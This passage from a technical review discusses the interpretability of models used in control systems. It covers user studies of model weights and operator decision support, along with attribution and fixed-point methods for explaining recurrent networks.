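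Participants guessed what the model would predict before seeing its prediction. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, but those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than the other three groups taken together. The average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, about a tenth of the average apartment's price. The heated room's model has nine inputs, so a caretaker might find its output hard to predict even when shown every weight.

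*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a decision tree for control tasks that has a short linear formula in each leaf. For example, one leaf might set a car's acceleration to 0.1 times the distance to the car ahead, minus 2, so a distance of 30 metres gives 1 metre per second squared. These formulas allow finer control than the fixed actions in Ruddick's battery tree. In simulated driving, the trees matched the methods they were compared with or outperformed them by up to 33 per cent, and they used 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks.

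In one study, 34 people rated these trees as easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. Such ratings are useful but can differ from what people do. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two weights said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely.

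### Following good advice and catching mistakes

On ordinary apartments, participants who had a model were more accurate than those who had none, but they would have been most accurate if they had copied its predictions. Seeing the model's weights did not help them do this.

In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured reliance by how far people changed their minds:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|} .$$

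Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. A caretaker who expects 19 °C, sees a forecast of 17 °C and settles on 18 °C has a weight of advice of 0.5. The researchers also found no significant difference on this measure between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model without them.

The experiments included apartments with unusual layouts to test whether people would notice the model's errors. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted a price of $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who saw the weights could have found the reason, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw no weights. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average.

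| Experiment | Participants | Main change | People who saw the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Corrected the mistake less |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates came first | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual layouts | Corrected less, but only without the warning |

The weights may have distracted people from the layout. In the first two experiments, participants' guess of the model's prediction also stayed on the screen while they made their final estimate. People who understood the model had correctly guessed its inflated price, so seeing that number may have raised their own estimate. The fourth experiment had no guessing step, but without a warning, people who saw the weights still corrected the mistakes less. Distraction is therefore the more likely explanation there,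 although the researchers did not measure attention directly.

The researchers warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asked them to take this into account. The warning helped people who saw the model's weights more than people who did not, and the two groups then corrected the model's mistakes about equally well. A control system could give a similar warning about unusual sensor readings whether its model was linear or recurrent. However, the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. An automatic warning would miss some unusual readings and flag some normal ones.

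### Students in a simulated chemical plant

Experiments in simulated control rooms are closer to an operator's work, but they mostly test whether decision support helps at all. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested a support system with 48 volunteers, mostly students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The system used an influence diagram, a readable model that links possible faults and actions to their likely consequences. The researchers built the diagram mainly from the plant's physical equations.

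An opaque program trained by reinforcement learning then made the advice more precise. In one scenario, the diagram recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour, and the program narrowed this to 5.6. If the program's value had been outside that range, the system would have used the diagram's recommendation. This is similar to limiting the gains that a recurrent network can give a PID controller.

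Participants with the support responded faster than those without it in two of three scenarios and felt less frustrated, though the groups' overall workload scores did not differ significantly. But they did worse when they were asked, while working, about the state of the plant and what would happen next. The groups' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly, so participants with the support may not have noticed that they were following the plant less closely.

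Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the system. This is plausible, but someone following a short list of steps also has less reason to check other screens. A direct test of overreliance would be to have the system give wrong advice and count how many people follow it. The results also don't show the effect of seeing an interpretable model, because the screen showed participants the fault, its consequences and the recommended steps rather than the diagram.

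*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four levels of support in the same simulator, with 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The first group had to deal with every alarm, and the second had a system that filtered out less important ones. The third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had the AI support as well.

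The AI support led to faster reactions and recoveries in the two simpler scenarios. In the hardest scenario, participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms, and the only significant effect of the AI support was that they acknowledged more alarms. The support did not significantly reduce the error rate in any scenario.

In the comparison of the first two groups, filtering the alarms reduced errors during the flood. This evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers made 31 comparisons between these groups and would expect one or two significant results by chance. Still, reducing what operators have to look at may help more in an emergency than adding advice or explanations.

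The two plant studies are probably not independent. They share several authors and the same scenarios, and both compare 21 people with the AI support to 21 without it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an earlier nuclear study that also used students. The 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that it reduced decision time, errors and mental workload.

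They also propose a display that shows the likely consequences of following the system's advice. An operator could then see at once what would happen if one input changed, which most of Slack's participants found hard to work out for a linear model. Software can do this just as easily for a recurrent network by rerunning it with the changed input. The result would still be only the model's forecast, which could be wrong in the same way as the plain LSTM's insulin forecasts.

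### Air traffic controllers and two agents

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), professional air traffic controllers watched two programs, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic and said aloud what they thought of the decisions. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that had influenced the decision, and with Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

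The controllers could use this information to find faults. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, the faster aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes, so the controllers judged Hawk too cautious. They recognised the mistake because they knew how quickly such a situation becomes dangerous, which a layperson looking at the same display probably would not know.

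The controllers generally found Hawk easier to understand. Falcon's complete plans were useful, but one controller described them as "a lot to interpret". Understanding a program did not make the controllers trust it, and they became more negative about it when it repeatedly made poor decisions. Even with Hawk, they could not explain why the program kept steering one aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation.

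These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, and they did not measure how quickly or how often the controllers caught mistakes. The controllers also only observed, so they did not have to explain a decision to themselves while directing traffic.

### Whether the online results apply to control rooms

The apartment experiments may understate how hard it is to use a model's weights in a control room. Participants had eight facts to consider and no deadline, and at least one apartment in six was unusual. An operator may have hundreds of signals, only seconds to act and a model that makes a serious mistake once in several months. A loop that runs every five minutes produces 288 decisions a day. Checking the contributions behind each one for 30 seconds would take 2.4 hours, mostly on decisions with nothing wrong.

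But operators also have advantages over the online participants. They know the process, can often check a forecast against what happens next, and have much more reason to care about mistakes. People in the apartment experiments received the same payment however accurate they were. An experienced operator would probably object straight away to a model that predicts more heating will cool the room.

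The risk that extra detail will make people miss an unusual reading therefore seems likely to apply to control rooms, but the online experiments didn't measure how large that risk is for operators, or how operators would behave after months of using the same model. A simulator experiment could give trained operators identical recommendations with and without feature contributions, and introduce a few sensor faults. Varying the time available would show whether the contributions help only when operators have time to read them.

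Asking operators for their own judgement first, as in the third apartment experiment, would also be practical for some decisions. A caretaker could write down the temperature they expected at nine o'clock before looking at the forecast, but an operator with ten seconds to prevent a shutdown would not have time for this.

### The different needs of operators and engineers

An operator must decide immediately whether to act on a recommendation, while an engineer usually has hours or days to check whether the model is sound. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a program designed around this difference. After an exercise, instructors and controllers can replay each conflict between aircraft and see which strategy the program chose. The designers consider this detail essential for checking the program but think it would needlessly burden controllers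 during routine work. They base this view on the design and offer no experimental evidence for it.

Correct feature contributions are not always enough for an operator to decide what to do. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that monitor and assist factory workers, gives the example of a fatigue monitor. SHAP identified the movement of a chest sensor and maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors of fatigue. A data scientist can check whether those signals make sense, but a supervisor needs to know whether a worker should take a break.

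Operators may also need a choice of actions more than reasons for a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to support decisions in a power-grid control room. It offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and the operators choose and carry out the action. This lets them use information that isn't in the model, such as a repair crew's location, without interpreting the model's weights.

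It may be best to show operators an explanation only when they ask for one. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people used AI to help find brief arousals in sleep recordings. One participant said the explanations were often conclusive in uncertain cases, while another found them helpful but not decisive. These are individual opinions, but they suggest that explanations are most useful in the few cases where a person already has doubts.

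Engineers can make better use of weights because they can compare a weight's sign with known physics, try unusual inputs, or trace a strange forecast to a faulty sensor. In Rudin's work on New York's power grid, readable models exposed errors in the data. But experts can be overconfident too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which data scientists trusted SHAP and a tool for additive models too much and misused both. Ruddick noticed the harmful rule in his battery tree only after comparing the costs, although he could have read it before the experiment began.

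An engineer could reduce this risk by writing down the expected sign and rough size of each weight before looking at the fitted model. For the heated room, they might expect an extra kilowatt to add between 0.1 and 0.4 degrees in ten minutes. They would then need to explain a fitted weight of −0.2 or 2.0 before letting the model control the heater.

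## Tracing a recurrent network's output back to its inputs

Attribution methods can help an engineer find faults in a recurrent network, but many of these methods credited the wrong inputs in tests where researchers knew which inputs mattered. An engineer can compare each weight of the heated room's linear model with known physics. But in a recurrent network, a reading from an hour ago affects the forecast only through the recurrent state, which every later reading has also changed. An attribution method therefore has to follow the reading's effect through all the steps in between.

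### How an old input's gradient fades

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is how much the output changes per unit when one input changes very slightly. Consider a recurrent state that consists of a single number:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t .$$

If $x_t$ rises by 1, $h_t$ also rises by 1, $h_{t+1}$ by 0.9 and $h_{t+2}$ by 0.81. After ten steps, $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, of the effect remains, and after fifty steps about half a per cent. The gradient is a correct explanation here because the model is linear and its state retains little of the old input.

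For any recurrent network with final state $h_T$ and output $y$, the chain rule multiplies the step-by-step derivatives in the same way:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} .$$

In an LSTM, the most direct path runs through the cell value. If we hold the gates fixed, the effect of an old cell value on the final output is

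$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} = o_T \odot \bigl(1-\tanh^2 c_T\bigr) \odot f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{t+1} ,$$

so the forget gates determine how quickly it fades.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that this fading makes gradients favour the latest time steps. Their formula overstates the fading because it applies the output gate at every step, while the path through the cell passes that gate only once. With a forget gate of 0.99 and an output gate of 0.5, their formula leaves less than 0.1 per cent of the gradient after ten steps, instead of about 45 per cent.

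Their experiment is better evidence. They hid a block of shifted values in random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps, and trained an LSTM to tell whether the shift was up or down. With the block between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM was right 98.6 per cent of the time, so it must have used the block. But the overlap between the block and the gradients was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score also falls when the gradients are small everywhere, so it may exaggerate how poorly their locations matched the block.

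### An input that decides the output but has almost no gradient

A gate that is almost fully open or closed can hide an input's effect. Suppose a contact on the room's window gives $x = 1$ when the window is open and 0 when it is closed. A gate with the value $\sigma(20x - 10)$ multiplies a signal that would lower the forecast by 5 °C. The gate is at 0.99995 with the window open and 0.00005 with it closed, so the window decides whether the forecast falls by 5 degrees. With the window open, however, the gradient is only

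$$-5 \times 20 \times 0.99995 \times 0.00005 \approx -0.005 .$$

A display that ranked inputs by gradient would put the window near the bottom.

Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by measuring the slope at many points between a baseline $x'$ and the actual input $x$. For a network $F$, the contribution of input $j$ is

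$$(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + a(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,da .$$

If the baseline is a closed window, the path crosses the region where the gate opens, and the window's contribution is −5.00. The contributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast. In practice the calculation uses a limited number of points, and this sum can be used to check it. With five evenly spaced points, the window gets −4.30, which is 0.70 short, so five are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points, but used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM that translated text.

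How much each input is credited for the output depends on the baseline. A black image is a natural baseline for a picture, but setting every sensor reading to zero would describe a freezing room, so using readings from a typical day makes more sense.

Two sound methods can give different results even with the same baseline. Suppose a boiler supplies 1 kW of heat, the pipes can carry 3 kW, and the room receives the lower of the two. From a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients attributes all the heat to the boiler, while Shapley values attribute half to the boiler and half to the pipes. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

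### Dividing the output inside the LSTM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output backwards through the network, in proportion to what each part added. In the LSTM unit from the first section, the new cell value of 0.62 was the sum of 0.72 from memory and −0.10 from the new candidate. If the cell value has a relevance of 0.62, LRP assigns 0.72 to the old memory and −0.10 to the candidate. Repeating this at every step traces the output back to the inputs.

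Gates are difficult for LRP because it has to divide credit between two numbers that the network multiplies. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) extended LRP to such products with a rule that gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) derives this rule mathematically for standard LSTMs, but notes that other designs may need a different one. Under this rule, the window contact would receive no credit if it affected the forecast only through a gate. In a full LSTM, the contact also feeds the candidate value, so it may receive some credit by that route. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function.

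Contextual decomposition works forwards and can score a whole stretch of time. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, split the LSTM's state at each step into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t .$$

The first part comes only from the chosen stretch, such as last night's heating, and the second comes from everything else, including interactions between the two. To split a curved function such as $\tanh$, the method averages over the orders in which the terms can be added. With terms of 1 and 2, the first term contributes 0.76 if it is added first and 0.03 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.40. The second term's share is 0.60, and the two shares sum to $\tanh(3)$, or about 1.00.

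In a restaurant review, the method rated "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, while the other methods rated "favorite" as negative or neutral. For a controller, separating a block of inputs from its context could show whether a night of heating raised the forecast by itself or only when combined with a sunny morning.

### TimeSHAP and long histories

Ordinary SHAP, applied only to the latest reading, keeps the recurrent state fixed, so it attributes none of the output to earlier readings. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) extended SHAP to whole sequences to explain a recurrent network that detects stolen bank accounts. The method replaces entire events, or one feature throughout the sequence, with average values and measures how the output changes. On average, the latest event accounted for only 41 per cent of the network's score.

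The typical history had about 139 events, which can form $2^{139}$ subsets. TimeSHAP therefore samples up to 32,000 subsets and groups old events together. To find which events to group, it splits the history into an old block and a recent one, and calculates their Shapley values from the four combinations of the two blocks. It moves the split back in time until the old block's contribution falls below a threshold, then treats that block as a single input. With the threshold Bento and colleagues chose, the median number of inputs fell from 138.5 to 14.

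The results still varied a great deal. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the contributions was 98 per cent of their average size, compared with 171 per cent without grouping. Grouping can also hide important events. If one old event adds 0.3 and another subtracts 0.3, their combined contribution is zero.

In the heated room, each of yesterday's heater readings matters little, but together they determine how warm the walls are. The block of old readings might not fall below the threshold until it was very small, so grouping would save little time. An engineer could instead divide the day into six four-hour blocks, which need only $2^6 = 64$ runs, and accept the loss of detail.

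### The time each method takes

The table assumes a day of ten-minute readings (144 steps) and a network that takes 1 millisecond each for a forward and a backward pass through all of them. The counts for LRP, occlusion and contextual decomposition follow *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019). Occlusion replaces one time step with zeros and measures the change in output, much like the sensitivity score for fusion alarms.

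| Method | Passes through the network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 ms |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 ms |
| Occlusion of every step | 144 forward | 144 ms |
| Contextual decomposition of every step | 144 longer forward passes | over 144 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | 40 to 600 ms |
| TimeSHAP, 32,000 samples | 32,000 forward | 32 s |

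Running many passes in parallel would shorten these times but require more hardware. An insulin program that runs every five minutes could use any of the methods, while a fusion alarm with 50 milliseconds to spare could use only the gradient, LRP, or integrated gradients with at most 25 points. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to explain the prediction at every time step, which suits a control loop but requires repeating the computation at each step.

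In *ExAMPC*, Allamaa, Patrinos and Son (2025) trained an LSTM and a random forest to imitate a predictive controller, and proposed using SHAP to explain what the models learned. One of their examples is a simulated racing car with readings every 20 milliseconds. An explanation that took 32 seconds would arrive 1,600 readings late, so engineers could use it to tune the controller but not to intervene in time. It would also explain the imitating model, which may behave differently from the original controller.

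### Attention weights as an explanation

Some recurrent networks include an attention layer, which computes a weight $\alpha_t$ for each time step and predicts from the weighted sum of the hidden states, $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. The weights may not reliably measure each step's importance, even though they are positive and add up to 1. Obtaining them takes no extra computation, because the network already uses them to make its prediction.

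Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on networks that classify text or answer questions. For film reviews, the attention weights and the gradients ranked a pair of words in the same order only about two-thirds of the time. In a simpler network without recurrence, the two agreed more than four-fifths of the time. Jain and Wallace also often found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

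The recurrent state helps explain why, because each $h_t$ already contains information from other steps. If the states at 8:50 and 9:00 are nearly identical, the network can move all the attention weight from one to the other without changing the forecast.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that a network's attention weights are not meaningless just because other weights are possible. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each example, without training a network that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that some of the tasks were poor tests. For news topics, giving every word equal weight lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network hardly needed attention.

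They then gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. In diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend elsewhere. The original weights therefore contained useful information about the words. But for distinguishing types of anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well (0.932 against 0.931), which supports Jain and Wallace's argument.

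The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an explanation. For an engineer who wants to know which inputs affected a forecast, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggests using methods designed for that purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues add that an input can also influence an LSTM through its memory cell, which attention weights leave out.

Attention weights may still be informative in a particular model. In *CVTA* (2026), removing the three variables with the most attention made forecasts of irregular time series consistently and substantially worse. An operator could run the same test before displaying a model's attention weights. The test would show whether the model uses those variables, but not whether it uses them correctly.

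### Tests with known answers

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues planted signals at known places in 70 artificial datasets, most with 50 features and 50 time steps. They trained several kinds of neural network and reported results only for those that were more than 95 per cent accurate. The attribution methods often found the right time step but then highlighted nearly every feature in it. In the heated room, such a method could show that something important happened at 8:50 but not whether it involved the heater or the window. For the LSTM, removing the inputs that a method ranked highest generally reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones.

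Their remedy first measures how much masking each time step changes the attributions, then does the same for each feature within the important steps, and multiplies the two scores. On a convolutional network, this raised a combined score for precision and recall from 0.225 to 0.335 when the signal's position varied, still far from the perfect score of 1. The remedy could require up to 2,550 new attributions for each explanation.

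Arras and colleagues used a much simpler task with an exact answer. They trained LSTMs with a single unit to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence of 4 to 10 steps, then tested the attributions on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The table shows the average share of the credit that each method assigned to the two steps containing the numbers. Spreading credit evenly across all steps would give those two about 15 per cent.

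| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100% | 98% |
| LRP, all credit to the signal | 100% | 99% |
| LRP, credit split in proportion | 18% | 15% |
| Occlusion | 100% | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 100% | 49% |

Subtraction is harder because the network has to store which number came first. A controller has a similar problem when it has to distinguish a warming room from a cooling one. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition failed because the gates were saturated. Gradient times input succeeded partly because the answer in this task is a linear function of the two numbers. When Arras and colleagues instead removed important words from film reviews, gradient times input achieved only 66 per cent of the effect of the best occlusion method, while LRP achieved 97 per cent.

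Baer (2026) points out in *xaitimesynth* that real records rarely show which time points drove a prediction, so researchers still rely on artificial data. Baer's software plants signals at known places so that researchers no longer have to build such tests from scratch. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) scores methods on a scale where 1 is perfect and a negative number is worse than random. But a planted signal shows only where the information is, not whether the network used it. If two sensors carry the same signal and the network uses only one, a correct attribution will seem to have missed the other.

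On real data, researchers usually remove the inputs that a method ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) did this with models that predict the length of hospital stays. On one model, the average change was 0.003 for TimeSHAP, 0.002 for randomly chosen inputs and 0.012 for WinIT, another method for time series. All three changes are small, perhaps because the remaining readings contained much of the same information.

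Another approach replaces the network with a simpler model and explains that model instead. *NVExplain* (2026) found that this worked well on readings from power-grid equipment but less well on exchange rates, influenza cases and weather, where the simpler model could not reproduce the network's nonlinear behaviour.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that the problem is giving each input a single score. If the heater warms the room at 8:10 and the warmer reading raises the forecast at 8:20, a list of scores can't show that one input acted through the other. The paper proves that standard methods fail its own criterion, which requires a map of such links. This is a good argument against using attributions to describe how a process works in general, but an engineer asking why one forecast was high may not need the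 whole map.

### Readings that never occur together

Many attribution methods test a network on inputs that could not occur. Suppose the room is at 15.0 °C on a cold morning, was at 15.1 °C ten minutes earlier, and averages 20 °C. Replacing only the current reading with the average gives the network an input in which the room warmed by 4.9 degrees in ten minutes. Nothing in its training determines how it should respond to this impossible jump, so the attribution may reflect an arbitrary reaction. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion failed at subtraction because the LSTMs had never been trained on a sequence with one of the two numbers missing.

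Integrated gradients partly avoids the problem by moving all the inputs together. Halfway to the average, the two readings would be 17.5 and 17.55 °C, which is plausible, but the window contact would be at 0.5, a value it never gives.

An engineer can also take replacement values from recorded mornings that resemble the present one. This keeps the inputs realistic, but it can attribute influence to a sensor the network ignores if that sensor's readings help predict those of a sensor the network uses.

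### Finding faults and predicting behaviour

Attributions have been most useful for pointing to possible problems that people can then check by other means, such as the wrong sign for insulin in the glucose study. TimeSHAP gave a lot of credit to customers' ages in a fraud detector, and an audit then found that the detector raised more false alarms for older people. TimeSHAP also gave no credit to two features, which turned out to have the same value in every sequence. In a chemistry network, integrated gradients gave identical credit to atoms with different neighbours, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to a flaw in the network's design.

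Attributions cannot guarantee how a network will behave on inputs it has not seen. Suppose that the heater never exceeded 2 kW in the records, and that two networks predict its effect on the temperature as

$$F(u) = 0.2u \qquad\text{and}\qquad G(u) = 0.2u + 5\max(0,\,u-2) .$$

Both networks make the same forecasts on every recorded day, and integrated gradients and Shapley values with a recorded baseline give the same attributions for both. At 3 kW, however, $F$ predicts a rise of 0.6 degrees and $G$ predicts 5.6. An engineer could find this difference by testing 3 kW, but could never test every sequence of readings a recurrent network might receive. Limiting the heater to 2 kW would protect the room from this error without any explanation of the network.

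## Recovering rules and dynamics from the recurrent state

Researchers can sometimes summarise a recurrent network's memory as a few time constants or a small table of states and rules. Such a summary describes how the network behaves over time, whereas an attribution explains one output. The methods have worked best on games, artificial languages and other simple tasks. Even then, a proof about the summary applies to the network only if someone shows that the two agree.

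### States that stop changing

When the inputs stay constant, a recurrent network's state often settles down. A state that the update leaves unchanged is a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find such states by minimising the speed at which the state changes. For a network with the update $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x)$, they would minimise

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h,x) - h\rVert^2 .$$

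The search can get stuck, so it starts from many states that the network visits in normal use. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 starting states. A state where $q$ reaches zero is a fixed point, and one where $q$ is very small is a slow point. Slow points are nearly as useful, since a memory that drifts over days is effectively permanent for a task that lasts minutes.

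A network with one unit could remember the alarm that closes a valve until somebody resets it:

$$h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t) .$$

With no input, the network has fixed points at −0.86, 0 and 0.86. Near 0.86, each step shrinks a small deviation to 39 per cent of its size, so the state returns. Near 0, each step multiplies a small deviation by about 1.5, so the state moves away. If −0.86 represents an open valve and 0.86 a closed one, an alarm pulse of 2 moves the state from −0.86 to 0.61, and it then climbs to 0.86 without further input. A pulse of 1 moves the state only to −0.28, and it falls back to −0.86. An engineer can work out from this that a single pulse weaker than 1.29 will not close the valve.

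Sussillo and Barak found the same mechanism in a network with 1,000 units, which they had trained to remember the positions of three switches. A brief pulse could set each switch to +1 or −1. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of positions. Most of the others were saddles that were stable in every direction except one. As they increased the strength of a pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle until it crossed over to the next memory.

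### Reading memory from the eigenvalues

Close to a fixed point, a network behaves almost like a linear model. If $d_t$ is the deviation from the fixed point and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the update, then

$$d_t \approx J\,d_{t-1} .$$

In certain directions, multiplying by $J$ only multiplies the deviation by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $k$ steps, the fraction $\lambda^k$ remains. The time constant, the number of steps after which about 37 per cent remains, is

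$$\tau = \frac{1}{\bigl|\ln|\lambda|\bigr|} .$$

An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a time constant of about 100 steps, or nearly 17 hours with ten-minute readings. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives about an hour and a half. If the walls of the heated room take most of a day to cool, an engineer can check whether the network has a time constant that long.

A network with a short time constant can still have a long memory. The valve network has an eigenvalue of 0.39 at each of its two stable points and a time constant of about one step, but it retains the alarm indefinitely. The eigenvalue describes how quickly small deviations from a stable point fade, while the network stores the alarm by occupying one stable point rather than the other.

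*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains that the Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies the linear description near most fixed points. The theorem does not apply when an eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1, the value a perfect memory would have. The paper adds that this gap has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

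Fixed points depend on the inputs, which is a bigger difficulty for control loops because sensor readings keep changing. Sussillo and Barak trained a second network to produce a wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. Each input had its own fixed point, and the eigenvalues there closely predicted the wave's frequency. An engineer could use the same calculation to look for oscillations in a controller, but would have to repeat it for many typical combinations of readings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses the same method to compare a network's slowest time constant with the longest one built into its units.

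### A running tally in review classifiers

Fixed-point analysis can show that a network has learned a computation that a much simpler model could do. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, studied networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In each network they found about 500 approximate fixed points lying along a line. Positive words pushed the state towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it, so the state's position was a running tally of positive and negative words.

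In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average review of about 175 words, the slowest direction would retain about 84 per cent of the first word's effect, and the next two about 17 per cent.

A linear model can also keep a tally by adding up a weight for each word. The table shows the share of test reviews each model classified correctly.

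| Reviews | Linear model | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| IMDB films | 88.5% | 86.9% |
| Stanford films | 79.7% | 80.1% |

On the IMDB reviews, the linear model beat all four types of recurrent network in the study. The LSTM's lead on Yelp may come from phrases such as "not bad", which a tally gets wrong, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues had not found a mechanism for handling them.

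The linear approximation of the LSTM had an error of only about 10 per cent over one step, but the errors built up over a review and made its classifications much worse than the network's. A linear model fitted directly to the reviews did far better. An engineer should therefore use the analysis to choose what kind of simple model to try, then fit that model to the data. The modified Kalman filter for brain signals came from a similar process.

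### Reducing hidden states to two

Some memories are better described as a list of states. Suppose a push button toggles a pump on and off. The input is 1 in each time step when someone presses the button and 0 otherwise. The pump is on if the number of presses so far is odd, which makes this the parity task. A linear model with lag features can't solve it. With weights of 1, the model gives the right answer after one press, but after two presses it gives 2 when the answer should be 0.

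A recurrent network may have a different hidden state after every input history. We can reduce the number of states by grouping histories that give the same output now and after any further inputs. The histories 1, 01 and 10 all leave the pump on. Another 0 keeps it on and another 1 turns it off, so their states belong together. The histories 0, 00 and 11, and the empty history, form the other group. Each further input either keeps a history in its group or moves it to the other, so two states are enough.

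| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | Off | On |
| On | 1 | On | Off |

This table is a finite-state machine. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, observed a similar reduction during training. They trained a 100-unit network on every sequence of up to ten symbols, or 2,047 histories including the empty one. At first the network fitted the data with a tree of separate states. Many of the states then merged, and the network began to answer correctly on much longer sequences, up to 10,000 symbols in their tests. In each of the 103,460 pairs that merged, the two states required the same outputs for every continuation.

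A recurrent network's states may merge during training because moving nearby states with the same required outputs closer together can reduce error. This happens only with enough data and small enough initial weights. States for short histories may stay separate even when they could have merged, so the extracted state machine can still contain duplicates that an engineer has to remove.

### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

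Nobody can compare every history by hand for a larger network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) automated the comparison with L*, an algorithm that builds a finite-state machine from two kinds of query. A membership query runs one sequence through the network and records the output. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine matches the network on every sequence, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

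The second query is too hard to answer exactly, so the method approximates it by dividing the network's possible hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state of a second machine. When this machine and the one L* proposed disagree about a sequence, the method runs the sequence through the network to see which is right. If the proposed machine was wrong, L* uses the sequence to improve it. If the second machine was wrong, one of its regions combined states that behave differently, so the method splits that region. The process stops when the machines agree or time runs out.

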